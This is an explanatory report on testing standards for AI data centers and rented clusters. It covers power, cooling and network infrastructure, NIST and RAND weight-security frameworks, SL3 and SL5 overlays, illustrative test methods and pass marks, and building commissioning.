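# Testing standards for the data centers and cloud computing that train and run AI

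## What AI infrastructure consists of and what a testing standard does

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model does its task well. Running the model, called inference, uses the finished weights to answer requests. Both require many specialised chips, which need electricity, cooling, networks, storage and control software. Many AI developers rent some or all of this infrastructure from other companies. A testing standard for it is a document that sets requirements and explains how to check each one. As of October 2026, no single standard covers the whole facility, although partial standards and drafts exist.

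### One training job, from the grid to the chip

In a data center that trains large language models, transformers step down the voltage from the power line, switchgear routes the current and isolates faults, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply bridge short interruptions, and backup generators take over in longer ones. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) lists these as the usual electrical equipment. Some operators also build their own power plants. For example, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, starts on gas turbines at the site and connects to the grid later to scale up, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research organisation Epoch AI.

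Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. A rack is a cabinet of servers a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI reports that a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts, while the processors in a current AI rack draw over 100. A later rack design in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* draws about 225 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so pumps push coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it to the air.

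The racks hold accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), but there are others, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. In NVIDIA's reference design for its DGX SuperPOD system (NVIDIA, 2025), for example, a rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two conventional processors. Eight racks form a unit of 576 GPUs that needs 1.2 megawatts, and the design extends to 128 racks and beyond. A cluster is a group of many accelerators joined by fast networks so that they can work on one job.

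Those networks have two layers. Within the rack, switches connect every GPU to every other at 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU. Between racks, each link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction, less than a tenth as much. The developer's job uses both layers constantly. Each accelerator works on a share of the data and must combine its corrections to the weights with those from all the others before the next step, so one slow link delays the whole cluster. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, write that hardware failures in facilities this dense occur daily and sometimes hourly, and that a single server failure can halt a run lasting several weeks.

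For that reason, the training job regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which engineers can restart after a failure. A checkpoint can take up terabytes, and training usually stops while the cluster writes it, as NVIDIA explains. The same storage system supplies the training data. If it stalls even briefly, expensive accelerators can sit idle, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of the power and equipment of such sites.

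The last part is a separate management network, which operators use to control the servers through a small controller in each machine. They can restart a server or replace its firmware, the software stored in a component that runs beneath the operating system. An intruder on this network could do much the same. NVIDIA writes that the devices on it "should be physically isolated from system users". In the same design, though, management traffic joins storage traffic on shared switches one level up, where only a software partition separates them. That may be good enough, but a tester given the requirement "isolate the management network" would not know whether to look for physical isolation or a software partition.

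A full-size facility contains thousands of copies of these parts. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses facilities on the ground as its baseline and estimates that a one-gigawatt facility has 8,000 racks of 120 kilowatts each and costs 35 to 60 billion dollars to build.

### Training and running a model strain different parts

The hardware that trained a model can also serve the finished model to customers, but the workload is different. Training is one large job in which all the accelerators work in sync. It reads data in large batches, writes checkpoints in bursts and puts heavy traffic on the links between racks. Inference consists of many small, mostly independent jobs, so storage handles a stream of small reads. Memory becomes the bottleneck, as Guo and Tomlinson describe. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip may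 have to reload the weights, along with stored intermediate results from the text so far.

Training and inference also look different from outside the cluster. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that inference needs constant internet traffic to reach customers, whereas a training cluster typically reads data that the operator has stored on site. The distinction has become less clear since developers began to train models by reinforcement learning, where the model generates many trial answers during training.

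A test result holds for the load used in the test, but may not hold for others. Electrical load is the clearest example. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026) reports that GPU activity can swing between 30% and 100% within seconds as a training phase changes or a batch of requests completes. A cooling system tested only under a steady artificial load has not been tested under these swings. The exact numbers deserve some caution because they come from a single preprint, which takes them from an earlier publication.

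### Who owns which part

Anyone who wants to use AI chips must possess them or, more commonly, rent time on them from a cloud company, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The building, the chips and the job running on them can belong to up to three parties.

| Arrangement | Who runs the building | Who runs the chips and the management network | Who runs the job |
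|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Large cloud company | Cloud company, or a landlord | Cloud company | Customer |
| Specialised GPU cloud | GPU cloud, or a landlord | GPU cloud | Customer |
| Space leased from a data center landlord | Landlord | Tenant | Tenant, or the tenant's customers |

Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out many kinds of computing and have added AI clusters. Specialised GPU clouds such as CoreWeave rent out little except accelerators. Data center landlords provide space, power and cooling for customers' own machines, an arrangement called colocation. NVIDIA wrote its reference design for customers who own their hardware and keep it in their own building or a colocation facility.

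A project's name may not show who develops it. The Abilene campus is named after OpenAI's Stargate project, but Crusoe develops it. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know who is using the computing inside a site, even when its location and size are public.

What a tester can inspect depends on who owns the equipment. A landlord can run the generators for an inspector but has no access to the tenant's firmware. A GPU cloud in leased space can open its servers to inspection but may have to ask another company for the chillers' maintenance records. A developer whose model weights are stored on rented machines is the customer with the most at stake, but may be able to inspect neither the servers nor the building. A test of a data center can therefore need the consent of several companies, and a pass may cover only the part that one of them controls.

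### What a testing standard contains

A usable standard specifies four things for each property it covers. The requirement states what must be true. The test method describes how to check this, in enough detail that two competent testers would do the same thing. The acceptance criterion is the measured result that counts as a pass. The evidence is the record that lets someone who was not at the test check the verdict.

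The storage system of the eight-rack unit can serve as a small example. NVIDIA suggests that it should write at 20 gigabytes per second for standard work and 62 for large models that handle several types of data. Those figures are guidance to customers, and the document expressly disclaims any warranty. To turn the lower figure into a test, one might proceed like this (the details are illustrative):

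- Requirement: the storage system accepts checkpoints from the whole unit at 20 gigabytes per second or more.
- Test method: all 144 trays write at once, 2 terabytes in total, ten times over. The clock stops only when the data has reached permanent storage.
- Acceptance criterion: the slowest of the ten runs takes no longer than 100 seconds.
- Evidence: time-stamped logs, the software versions and settings, a list of the equipment and the name of the tester.

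Dividing 2,000 gigabytes by 20 gigabytes per second gives 100 seconds. The wording of the test matters more than this calculation. Without the clause about permanent storage, the servers could hold the data in their own memory and report success almost at once, and the system would pass without permanently storing anything. Using the average run instead of the slowest would hide occasional stalls that leave the whole cluster waiting.

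Setting the pass mark also takes judgment. If a job saves a checkpoint after every 30 minutes of work and stops each time for 100 seconds, it loses 100 out of every 1,900 seconds, about 5% of its time. Storage that writes 62 gigabytes per second cuts the pause to 32 seconds and the loss to under 2%. Whether the difference justifies the more expensive storage depends on how often the cluster fails and what an idle hour costs. Whoever writes the standard has to weigh these factors, and readers cannot interpret the number in a test report unless the report explains the reasoning.

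People often use "standard" loosely to mean a law, a benchmark or a certificate. A law creates a duty and a penalty. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a limit known as a compute threshold. A law may refer to a standard for technical detail, and a standard may not bind anyone until a law or contract adopts it. A benchmark measures performance so that people can compare systems, usually without a pass mark. The TOP500 list, for example, ranks supercomputers by their speed on one type of calculation but doesn't pass or fail them. A certificate states that a particular product, site or organisation met particular requirements when the issuing body assessed it.

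Conformity assessment is the general term for any procedure that shows whether somebody has met a requirement, including testing, inspection, audit and certification. The operator, a customer or an outside body with no stake in the result can do it. Accreditation exists because the outside body may be incompetent. It is formal recognition, usually by a national accreditation body, that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a specified type of assessment. In the storage example, the operator's engineers could run the ten writes themselves, a laboratory could repeat them, and a certifier could issue a certificate based on the laboratory's report. Accreditation would apply to the laboratory and the certifier, not to the storage system.

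### Why governments want to test computing at all

Buyers obviously want storage that works. Governments have a further interest in compute governance, which is policy that acts on AI through the chips and data centers that supply its computing power, or "compute". Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the case for it in 2024. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost because these are information, while chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues therefore start from the premise that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties.

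Large-scale AI work is detectable, meaning that outsiders can notice it, because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power in one place. Satellite images provide decent evidence for this, since they show the cooling equipment that stands outdoors at large AI sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that Epoch AI compiles from such images, building permits and other open sources. Its coverage is partial, because finding the biggest campuses is much easier than accounting for every chip. The 13 large American sites in the database held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip), roughly 15% of the number that manufacturers had delivered worldwide by late 2025.

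Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging the network cable. Nobody can do this with model weights once copies are in circulation. Whoever has the chips has this control, so the ownership table also shows who can cut off access. A government that wants to cut off a user of rented chips would have to go through the cloud company.

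The third property matters most for testing. Sastry and colleagues write that compute "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", and it is easy enough to count chips and read their specifications. But in a footnote they distinguish the capacity of hardware from the amount of computing that went into a particular model, and they concede that measures of the latter are not yet fully standardised. The usual unit for that amount is FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them.

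Even a data center's computing capacity is hard to state as a single number. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts a one-gigawatt site at about 10^22 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates a fifth of that, 2 × 10^21, for Abilene, a site of about the same power. The most likely explanation is that the two figures assume different number formats, in which case both could be right. A chip performs several times more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on longer ones, and AI work has been moving towards the short formats. A rule that specified a rate without a number format would therefore be ambiguous.

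Some objections to basing policy on compute apply even if the measurements are accurate. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed limit covers fewer capable models over time. Some specialised models with worrying abilities never needed much compute. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which beat humans at predicting protein structures with fewer than 10^23 operations. They also warn that intrusive monitoring can leak private or commercial data and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can now get more ability out of a finished model by using more compute for each answer, which a rule that counts only training compute misses. These objections limit what compute rules can achieve, but testing is still necessary because any rule based on an amount of compute needs someone able to check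 that amount.

### The request of July 2025 and the uses of tests

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 actions, including the creation of "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". The plan gave the lead on these standards to the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including NIST's AI center CAISI, in collaboration with industry. ANSI, the private organisation that coordinates standard-setting in the United States, highlighted the recommendation the same day in *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025).

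The request is narrower than the phrase suggests, because it sets a security goal for a small class of government facilities. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it appears under a heading about data centers for military and intelligence use, and its stated purpose is resistance to the "most determined and capable nation-state actors". It has no deadline and does not cover the reliability of clusters or the measurement of computing. NIST's draft guidance of July 2026 cites the request, but that guidance is voluntary for private companies.

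Tests of AI infrastructure serve at least two purposes besides the one in the plan. The oldest is reliability. These tests check whether the power stays on, the cooling works and the chips compute correctly for weeks at a time. The failures they look for happen by chance, and both the operator and the customer want accurate results. Security tests check whether someone could steal the model weights or tamper with the machines, so the tester has to consider how an intelligent attacker would exploit whatever the checklist left out. The operator normally still wants accurate results, but does not always want to publish them.

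Checking claims made to governments or other states is harder, because the party being tested may have a reason to deceive. A company might report that a training run stayed below a threshold, or a state might assure another that it has no undeclared clusters. The operator making the claim also controls the meters, logs and firmware needed to confirm it. So far, regulators mostly take reported figures on trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical mechanism for verifying the computing that developers report.

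## Setting the scope: boundary, adversary and baseline

Before testing a cluster, a tester has to settle the scope, which consists of the boundary of the system, the adversary it should withstand, and the baseline, or the existing list of requirements the work starts from. Two competent testers who set different scopes can reach opposite verdicts on the same cluster and both be right. One may have checked only the servers, with ordinary criminals in mind, while the other included the building and assumed a hostile intelligence service.

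### Where the tested system ends

NIST's draft Special Publication (SP) 800-239, the work of Guo and Tomlinson, divides an AI data center into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the servers with their accelerators, the fast networks between them, and the software for training and inference.
- The data storage zone keeps the training data and model files.
- The access zone connects the site to the outside world. Users and administrators log in here, data enters and leaves, and a gateway receives requests to the models.
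- The management zone contains the tools with which operators configure the machines, monitor them and keep logs.

The layout comes from supercomputing. NIST's SP 800-223 (2024) defined the zones for machines that run scientific simulations, and SP 800-234 set out security controls for them. Guo and Tomlinson look for how AI sites differ. For example, the access zone handles a much larger workload at an AI site because it receives a stream of outside requests. Every connection between zones is also a place to test, since an intruder who breaks into one zone will probably try to reach the next.

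Some parts belong to two zones. The small controller in each server sits in the computing zone, but operators reach it through the management network. A tester who counted only the computers in the management zone would miss thousands of these controllers. The gateway's location can also vary, and it may sit in the computing zone if AI agents inside the cluster call a model.

The draft covers only this computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. They still describe threats from some of these areas, including attacks on power or cooling that take the cluster offline. The draft can mislead because it uses "AI data center" as a synonym for the computing environment. An operator could accurately report that its AI data center follows SP 800-239 even if nobody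 has inspected the site perimeter, the cooling systems or the contractors.

Copies of a model can also sit outside all four zones. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. A training run that spans several data centers also uses long-distance links between them, where Guo and Tomlinson warn of interception. It is safer for the tester to list every place that holds a copy of the weights, or will hold one during the run, and draw the boundary around all of them.

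Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a revision of Guo and Tomlinson's text by early October. Even a final version would not be a testing standard, because the draft is groundwork for later guidelines and its suggestions are general, such as logging all requests or verifying every user and device. More specific work may already be under way. The programme of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk by Tomlinson on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework".

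It is less clear whether the guidance will apply to the military and intelligence sites the White House had in mind, because NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve. The guidance may affect private companies sooner. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein points out that earlier NIST security publications ended up in federal contracts, and that this one could too.

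### Which attacker the test assumes

The usual scale of attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. It has five security levels, each for a stronger type of attacker:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who look for easy targets.
- SL3: organised criminal groups, and insiders such as employees.
- SL4: routine operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, which in practice belong to states.
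- SL5: the top-priority operations of those same institutions.

RAND (2024) examined 38 ways to attack, in nine categories from simple deception of staff to a military takeover, and estimated how feasible each was for each type of attacker. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the model's software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These figures are judgments, since nobody has a record of all such attempts, but they still show why a verdict of "secure" means little unless it specifies the type of attacker.

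The level also determines how much skill, time and money a tester should assume the attacker has. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the SL5 attacker to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to a billion dollars on the operation. No test attack can reproduce an operation of that scale. A successful test attack still shows that the site falls short of SL5, but a failed one is little evidence that the site meets it, so the verdict has to rest mostly on evidence about design and construction.

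A security level should also be stated with the asset it covers, because a site that is hard to steal from could well be easy to disrupt. The original scale concerns the theft of weights. RAND later extended it to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. These can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so they need different checks. Thiergart and colleagues also include sabotage and loss of service.

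RAND offered the levels as guidelines and advised against treating them as compliance requirements, but people use them as grades. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report in which two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the claim. Even if it is accurate, outsiders could learn little from it without knowing which systems the assessors examined and against which list.

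RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, or individual safeguards, such as access rules and inspections. They address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, and an organisation should be able to introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. The priorities in RAND's 2024 study illustrate the work involved. The study recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and harden the interfaces through which weights could leave. It also recommends a programme against insider threats and the use of confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. RAND found that none of these measures was widely used at the time.

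SL5 requires a different kind of facility. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology that brings together AI developers, data center operators, chip suppliers and government specialists. The draft describes a network with no outside connection, where "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, hold the protected models. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft even if the other defences fail. The limit can work because model weights are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes the same point about terabyte-scale weights. One terabyte would take about 93 days to leave through a link of 1 megabit per second.

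The limit also hampers the owner. Training across several sites requires constant exchange of large amounts of data, and anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. They list it as an open question, along with whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help.

Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as construction and chip design. The aim is to let a developer activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. A site that met every requirement in this version would still not be at SL5, because later versions will add most ordinary high-security controls. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading developers does not reach SL5 either.

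RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a more limited goal that builders could reach with proven technology. The sites would only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access, which would make them easier to test. RAND accepts that these restrictions make the design unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

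### How an overlay turns a general catalogue into requirements

The SL3 and SL5 documents both build on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. The catalogue has to suit very different organisations, so many of its controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a special setting. It starts from a chosen set of controls, adds any others the setting needs, fills in blanks, and gives guidance where the general text is too vague.

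For example, NIST's control for entrances, PE-3(8), requires "access control vestibules", small spaces between two interlocking doors, at locations the organisation specifies. Thiergart and colleagues specify all entry and exit points of the "red zones", the hardened areas for protected information. They also add multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect when someone slips in behind another person. An inspector can then list the entrances and check each one.

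Other controls in the same overlay deal with AI equipment more directly:

- AC-3(2), dual authorization: two people must approve sensitive actions. The overlay applies this to operations on protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest of five staff clearance levels.
- CM-7(5), authorised software: only approved programs may run. In a weight enclave, this means code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Engineers may not write and run code there interactively.
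- SA-4, acquisition: purchase contracts must specify security features in the accelerators, early enough for the chip maker to design them in. Racks that process protected models need shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz.
- SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance: the buyer must check a sample of accelerators. The host computer must be unable to read protected memory, unsigned firmware must fail to load, and attestation must work. Attestation is cryptographic evidence from a device of its identity and of the software it is running.

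Some of these controls are easier to test than others. The shielding requirement sets a numerical limit over a frequency range, so a laboratory can measure whether a rack lets through more than one ten-billionth of the signal's power. The accelerator checks are close to a test method, but the overlay does not specify the sample size or which attacks to attempt. AC-4(15) requires organisations to screen all incoming data for content that could corrupt or manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues write that even the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they leave the detection thresholds to each organisation. Two sites with very different protection could therefore both claim to meet this requirement.

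An overlay does inherit some test methods. SP 800-53A, a companion to the catalogue, describes what an assessor should examine, whom to interview and what to test for each control. But these procedures cover the general text of the controls and don't explain how to check whether an accelerator protects its memory from the host.

NIST is also writing its own AI overlays, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* lists the uses of AI they are planned to cover, such as adapting generative AI, fine-tuning predictive models and running AI agents. Because the overlays focus on how organisations use AI, someone testing a training cluster will find only part of what they need in them.

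NIST's preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile is even more general. It starts from the desired outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing cyber risk, and adds advice on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting AI-enabled attacks. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the draft also proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each detailed outcome. These priorities can help managers plan work, but they provide no basis for setting a test's pass marks.

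### What ordinary security catalogues miss

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a think-tank study, surveyed the most widely used security standards to find where their assumptions fail at a site that trains advanced models and has a single owner and user. Most of the standards still work for the settings they were designed for, and many of their controls remain useful at AI sites, but the study found six gaps.

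The most basic problem is inspecting traffic. Conventional security monitors the data that enters and leaves a site, and places inspection devices at boundaries inside it. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data flow between accelerators over networks that have no equivalent inspection points. If a control requires an overlay writer to list the points where traffic will be inspected, the writer has none to list for these networks.

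Detection and response have a related problem. Monitoring tools designed for office networks may not keep up with the traffic, and an operator who isolates suspicious machines may have to stop an expensive training run. The study also found no common vocabulary for incidents such as theft of weights or tampering with a checkpoint. NIST has started working on this. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident guide, SP 800-61, to cover attacks on AI systems and possibly harm from misuse or malfunction.

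Two gaps concern equipment with unusual control over the cluster. The first is the management network, which an intruder can use to spread from one compromised component to many machines. The second is the accelerators, network cards and switches, which all contain firmware that the owner has to trust. Because so few companies make this hardware, buyers have little leverage to demand better security.

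The study also found that existing standards do not adequately protect checkpoints, which a thief can steal as copies of the model. The final gap is that few data center standards outside classified settings deal properly with electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment, even though a capable state could exploit them.

In the interim, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from SP 800-53B's high-impact set, a ready-made selection of controls for systems where a breach would do severe damage. Operators should then record where accelerator networks need substitute measures, protect checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems, and isolate the management network.

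The European standards body ETSI fills some of these gaps in TS 104 033, a 2026 specification for computing platforms that host AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification requires platforms to isolate users who share an accelerator, protect models during storage, transmission and processing, and recover training after a failure or attack. It also provides for a "model bill of materials", a verifiable record of how developers built and trained a model.

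Some of these requirements are easy to test. For example, the specification prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have full control over a machine, so a tester can try to log in to one remotely. The requirement to detect attacks on inference is harder to test, because a tester would need a list of attacks, a minimum detection rate and a tolerable number of false alarms to decide whether a system passes.

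### An overlay or a new standard

| Document | Scope | Status in October 2026 | What it gives a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson | Computing environment of an AI data center | Draft, comments closed | Threats and suggested measures, without test methods |
| AI overlays (COSAiS), by NIST | Organisations that use or adapt AI | In development | Requirements, with general procedures in SP 800-53A |
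| Cyber AI Profile, by NIST | Cybersecurity of organisations that use AI | Preliminary draft | Desired outcomes and priorities |
| SL3 standard, by RAND | Model weights, against organised crime and insiders | Published, voluntary | 262 requirements |
| SL5 overlay, by Thiergart and colleagues | Leading AI developers' sites, against the most capable states | Version 0.1, voluntary | Requirements, some with measurable limits |
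| TS 104 033, as described by Help Net Security | Platforms that host AI in data centers and smaller local sites | Published | Requirements |
| Gap analysis, by the Foundation for American Innovation | Training sites with a single owner and user | Published study | Gaps and recommendations |

The practical case for overlays is strong. Many organisations with high security needs already use SP 800-53, and their assessors know it. An overlay shows them only what is new or different, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. The US government can also add an overlay to contracts quickly, because its contractors already have to implement the base catalogue.

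Others want a dedicated standard. IAPS interviewed or consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, and recommends that Western governments develop one in phases, starting with current best practice. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that AI data centers have received no separate security effort, and proposes a six-layer framework.

The SL5 draft itself provides some of the best evidence for this side. Thiergart and colleagues had to write their construction requirements in a separate chapter because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent. They took the requirements from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms. At the July workshop, the Task Force presented a further overlay on those rules. A site could end up with one overlay for its computers and another for its building, and someone would have to check that the two together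 cover every cable and contractor.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the first phase of a dedicated standard could be an overlay. For storage, access and management, familiar controls still apply, so an overlay is probably the better choice. The accelerators and the networks between them need new test methods, whether those are published in an overlay or a dedicated standard.

### Scoping the tests for a rented cluster

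Suppose a developer wants to train a valuable model on 20,000 accelerators rented from a specialised GPU cloud, which leases space in a landlord's building. With four accelerators per server and 72 per rack, as in NVIDIA's reference design, the cluster has 5,000 servers in 278 racks.

The boundary should include all 5,000 servers and their controllers, the storage for data and checkpoints, the log-in and data transfer machines, the GPU cloud's management tools, and any office computer that can receive a copy of the weights. The tester relies on the landlord's records for the building and writes in the report that nobody tested the building independently.

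SL3 is a reasonable choice for the adversary, with theft of the weights as the harm to prevent. SL3 covers insiders, who in a rented cluster include the GPU cloud's own administrators, so the developer's supplier is also a potential attacker. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" of this kind among users, model owners and operators.

The baseline is the high-impact set from SP 800-53B, with additions for accelerators and checkpoints. Three of the resulting tests might look like this (the tests and pass marks are illustrative):

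| Zone and control | Requirement | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management: AC-4, information flow | Software in a customer's job cannot reach the server controllers | From one rented server in every rack, try to connect to all 5,000 controllers. Repeat from an authorised management machine. | The management machine reaches all 5,000, and the rented servers reach none |
| Storage: AC-3(2), dual authorization | No single person can copy a checkpoint out of the cluster | Store a dummy checkpoint. One administrator from each privileged role tries to export it alone, then two authorised people try together. | Every solo attempt fails, the joint attempt succeeds, and the log records them all |
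| Computing: SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance | Accelerators refuse firmware that the manufacturer has not signed | The tester picks 300 accelerators at random and tries to install an altered version on each | All 300 refuse it and keep running the approved version |

The management and storage tests each include an attempt that should succeed. Otherwise, a cluster with its controllers switched off would pass the connection test, and a broken export function would look like good security. The developer needs the GPU cloud's written permission, because an unannounced scan of the management network would look like an attack and might breach the rental contract.

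The tester samples 300 accelerators because, if 1% of all the accelerators accepted altered firmware, a random sample of that size would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing them all. A clean result therefore gives roughly 95% confidence that the fault affects fewer than 1% of the accelerators. This is useful for detecting a manufacturing or configuration error that affects many accelerators, but nearly useless against an attacker who has tampered with a single one, since the sample has only a 1.5% chance of including it. If the developer chose SL5 instead of SL3, the tester would have to check all 20,000 accelerators and look for alterations that this test cannot reveal.

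## Testing power, cooling and the building

The tester of the rented cluster above had to rely on the landlord's records for the building. The most useful come from commissioning, the series of tests an owner runs before accepting a new data center. A commissioning agent, usually an outside engineering firm, writes the test scripts, watches the tests and keeps a list of faults the builder still has to fix.

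### Commissioning, from the factory to the first power cut

The industry divides commissioning into numbered levels. *Commissioning and Performance Validation*, guidance from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, uses five levels, and some firms add a level 0 for design review.

Level 1 takes place at the factory, where the manufacturer shows that a machine works before shipping it. Wicks's *Data Center Commissioning* gives the example of a 2-megawatt generator that runs under a simulated load. The tester measures its output, temperature and fuel use, and how far the voltage drops when a large load arrives suddenly. The generator passes if it meets the figures in the purchase contract throughout the run. Sandberg points out that the factory test is also the last chance to ask for changes before delivery.

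Level 2 covers delivery and installation. An inspector checks each machine for transport damage and confirms that its rating and position match the drawings. Level 3 tests components one by one before whole systems run. Typical checks cover cable insulation, the direction pumps turn and circuit breaker settings. Each reading has to fall within the limits set by the manufacturer or the design.

At level 4, engineers run each complete system under load. The servers have usually not arrived yet, so engineers use load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw power and give off heat as servers would. Averna, a supplier of test systems, recommends introducing faults at this stage and measuring the temperatures of the cooling supply and return. For example, a cooling system might pass if its supply stays within 1 °C of the set temperature both while the load rises from zero to full and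 when one pump stops.

Level 5 tests everything together. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta data center where the plans give each main switchboard 2.7 megawatts for computing equipment and 0.3 megawatts for cooling. An integrated test of one such block could run like this (the script and pass marks are illustrative):

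1. Load banks draw 2.7 megawatts until all temperatures are steady.
2. Engineers cut the grid supply. The batteries must take over without a gap long enough to restart a server.
3. The generators must start, synchronise and carry the full load within 15 seconds. Meanwhile, the coolant supply may warm by no more than 2 °C.
4. Engineers repeat the cut with one generator disabled, then with one pump disabled.
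5. Grid power returns, and the load must move back to it without a second interruption.

The script has to allow time for the batteries to recharge. The equipment maker ABB warns that an integrated test leaves them with less charge for later tests. If engineers repeat the power cut too soon, the block may fail because of a flat battery, and they won't learn whether it could have coped with the missing generator.

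Sampling made sense for the firmware of 20,000 accelerators, but it does not suit a building with a few dozen generators and pumps. The trade magazine Mission Critical says that the team must verify every design criterion and document every retest. AI projects rarely have enough time for this. ASHRAE reports that construction now often starts before the design is finished, and that commissioning, which comes last, is under pressure when the schedule slips. It suggests handing over the building in smaller blocks so that testing can start earlier, but advises against moving on until someone has received and reviewed the report of the previous test. Blocks that pass separately still need a joint test if they share fuel, chilled water or control software, because these only meet their full load when all the blocks run at once.

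### Dense racks and liquid cooling

Meta budgeted 17.7 kilowatts for a rack of H100 accelerators and 49.6 kilowatts for a rack of the newer GB200, and other designs use several times more. The air in a large hall warms slowly after the cooling stops, but a liquid loop holds little coolant for the heat it carries. If a 100-kilowatt rack contains 20 litres of water and the pumps stop, the water warms by about 1.2 °C every second. Generators that take 15 seconds to start would be too slow, so the pumps need battery power, as the servers do. A level 5 test that heats only the air would miss this rapid warming of the coolant.

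Liquid cooling also has to be tested for leaks, coolant quality and flow. To check for leaks, a crew fills the pipes, raises the pressure above its normal working level and holds it there for several hours. The loop passes if the pressure, corrected for temperature, stays constant. The crew should do this before the servers arrive, because a leak found later may already have damaged them.

Dirt in the coolant can block the narrow channels in the cold plates, the metal plates that sit on the chips. Crews flush the loop through filters until samples meet limits on particles and chemistry. ASHRAE warns against cutting this work short, because fouled plates can cause long delays. Its commissioning guidance sets no numerical limits, so the project team has to get them from the equipment makers. Load banks are a poor check for blockages because their passages are usually wider than those in a cold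 plate. It is better to measure the pressure drop across each rack again once the real servers are running. If it has risen at the same flow, something is probably blocking the channels.

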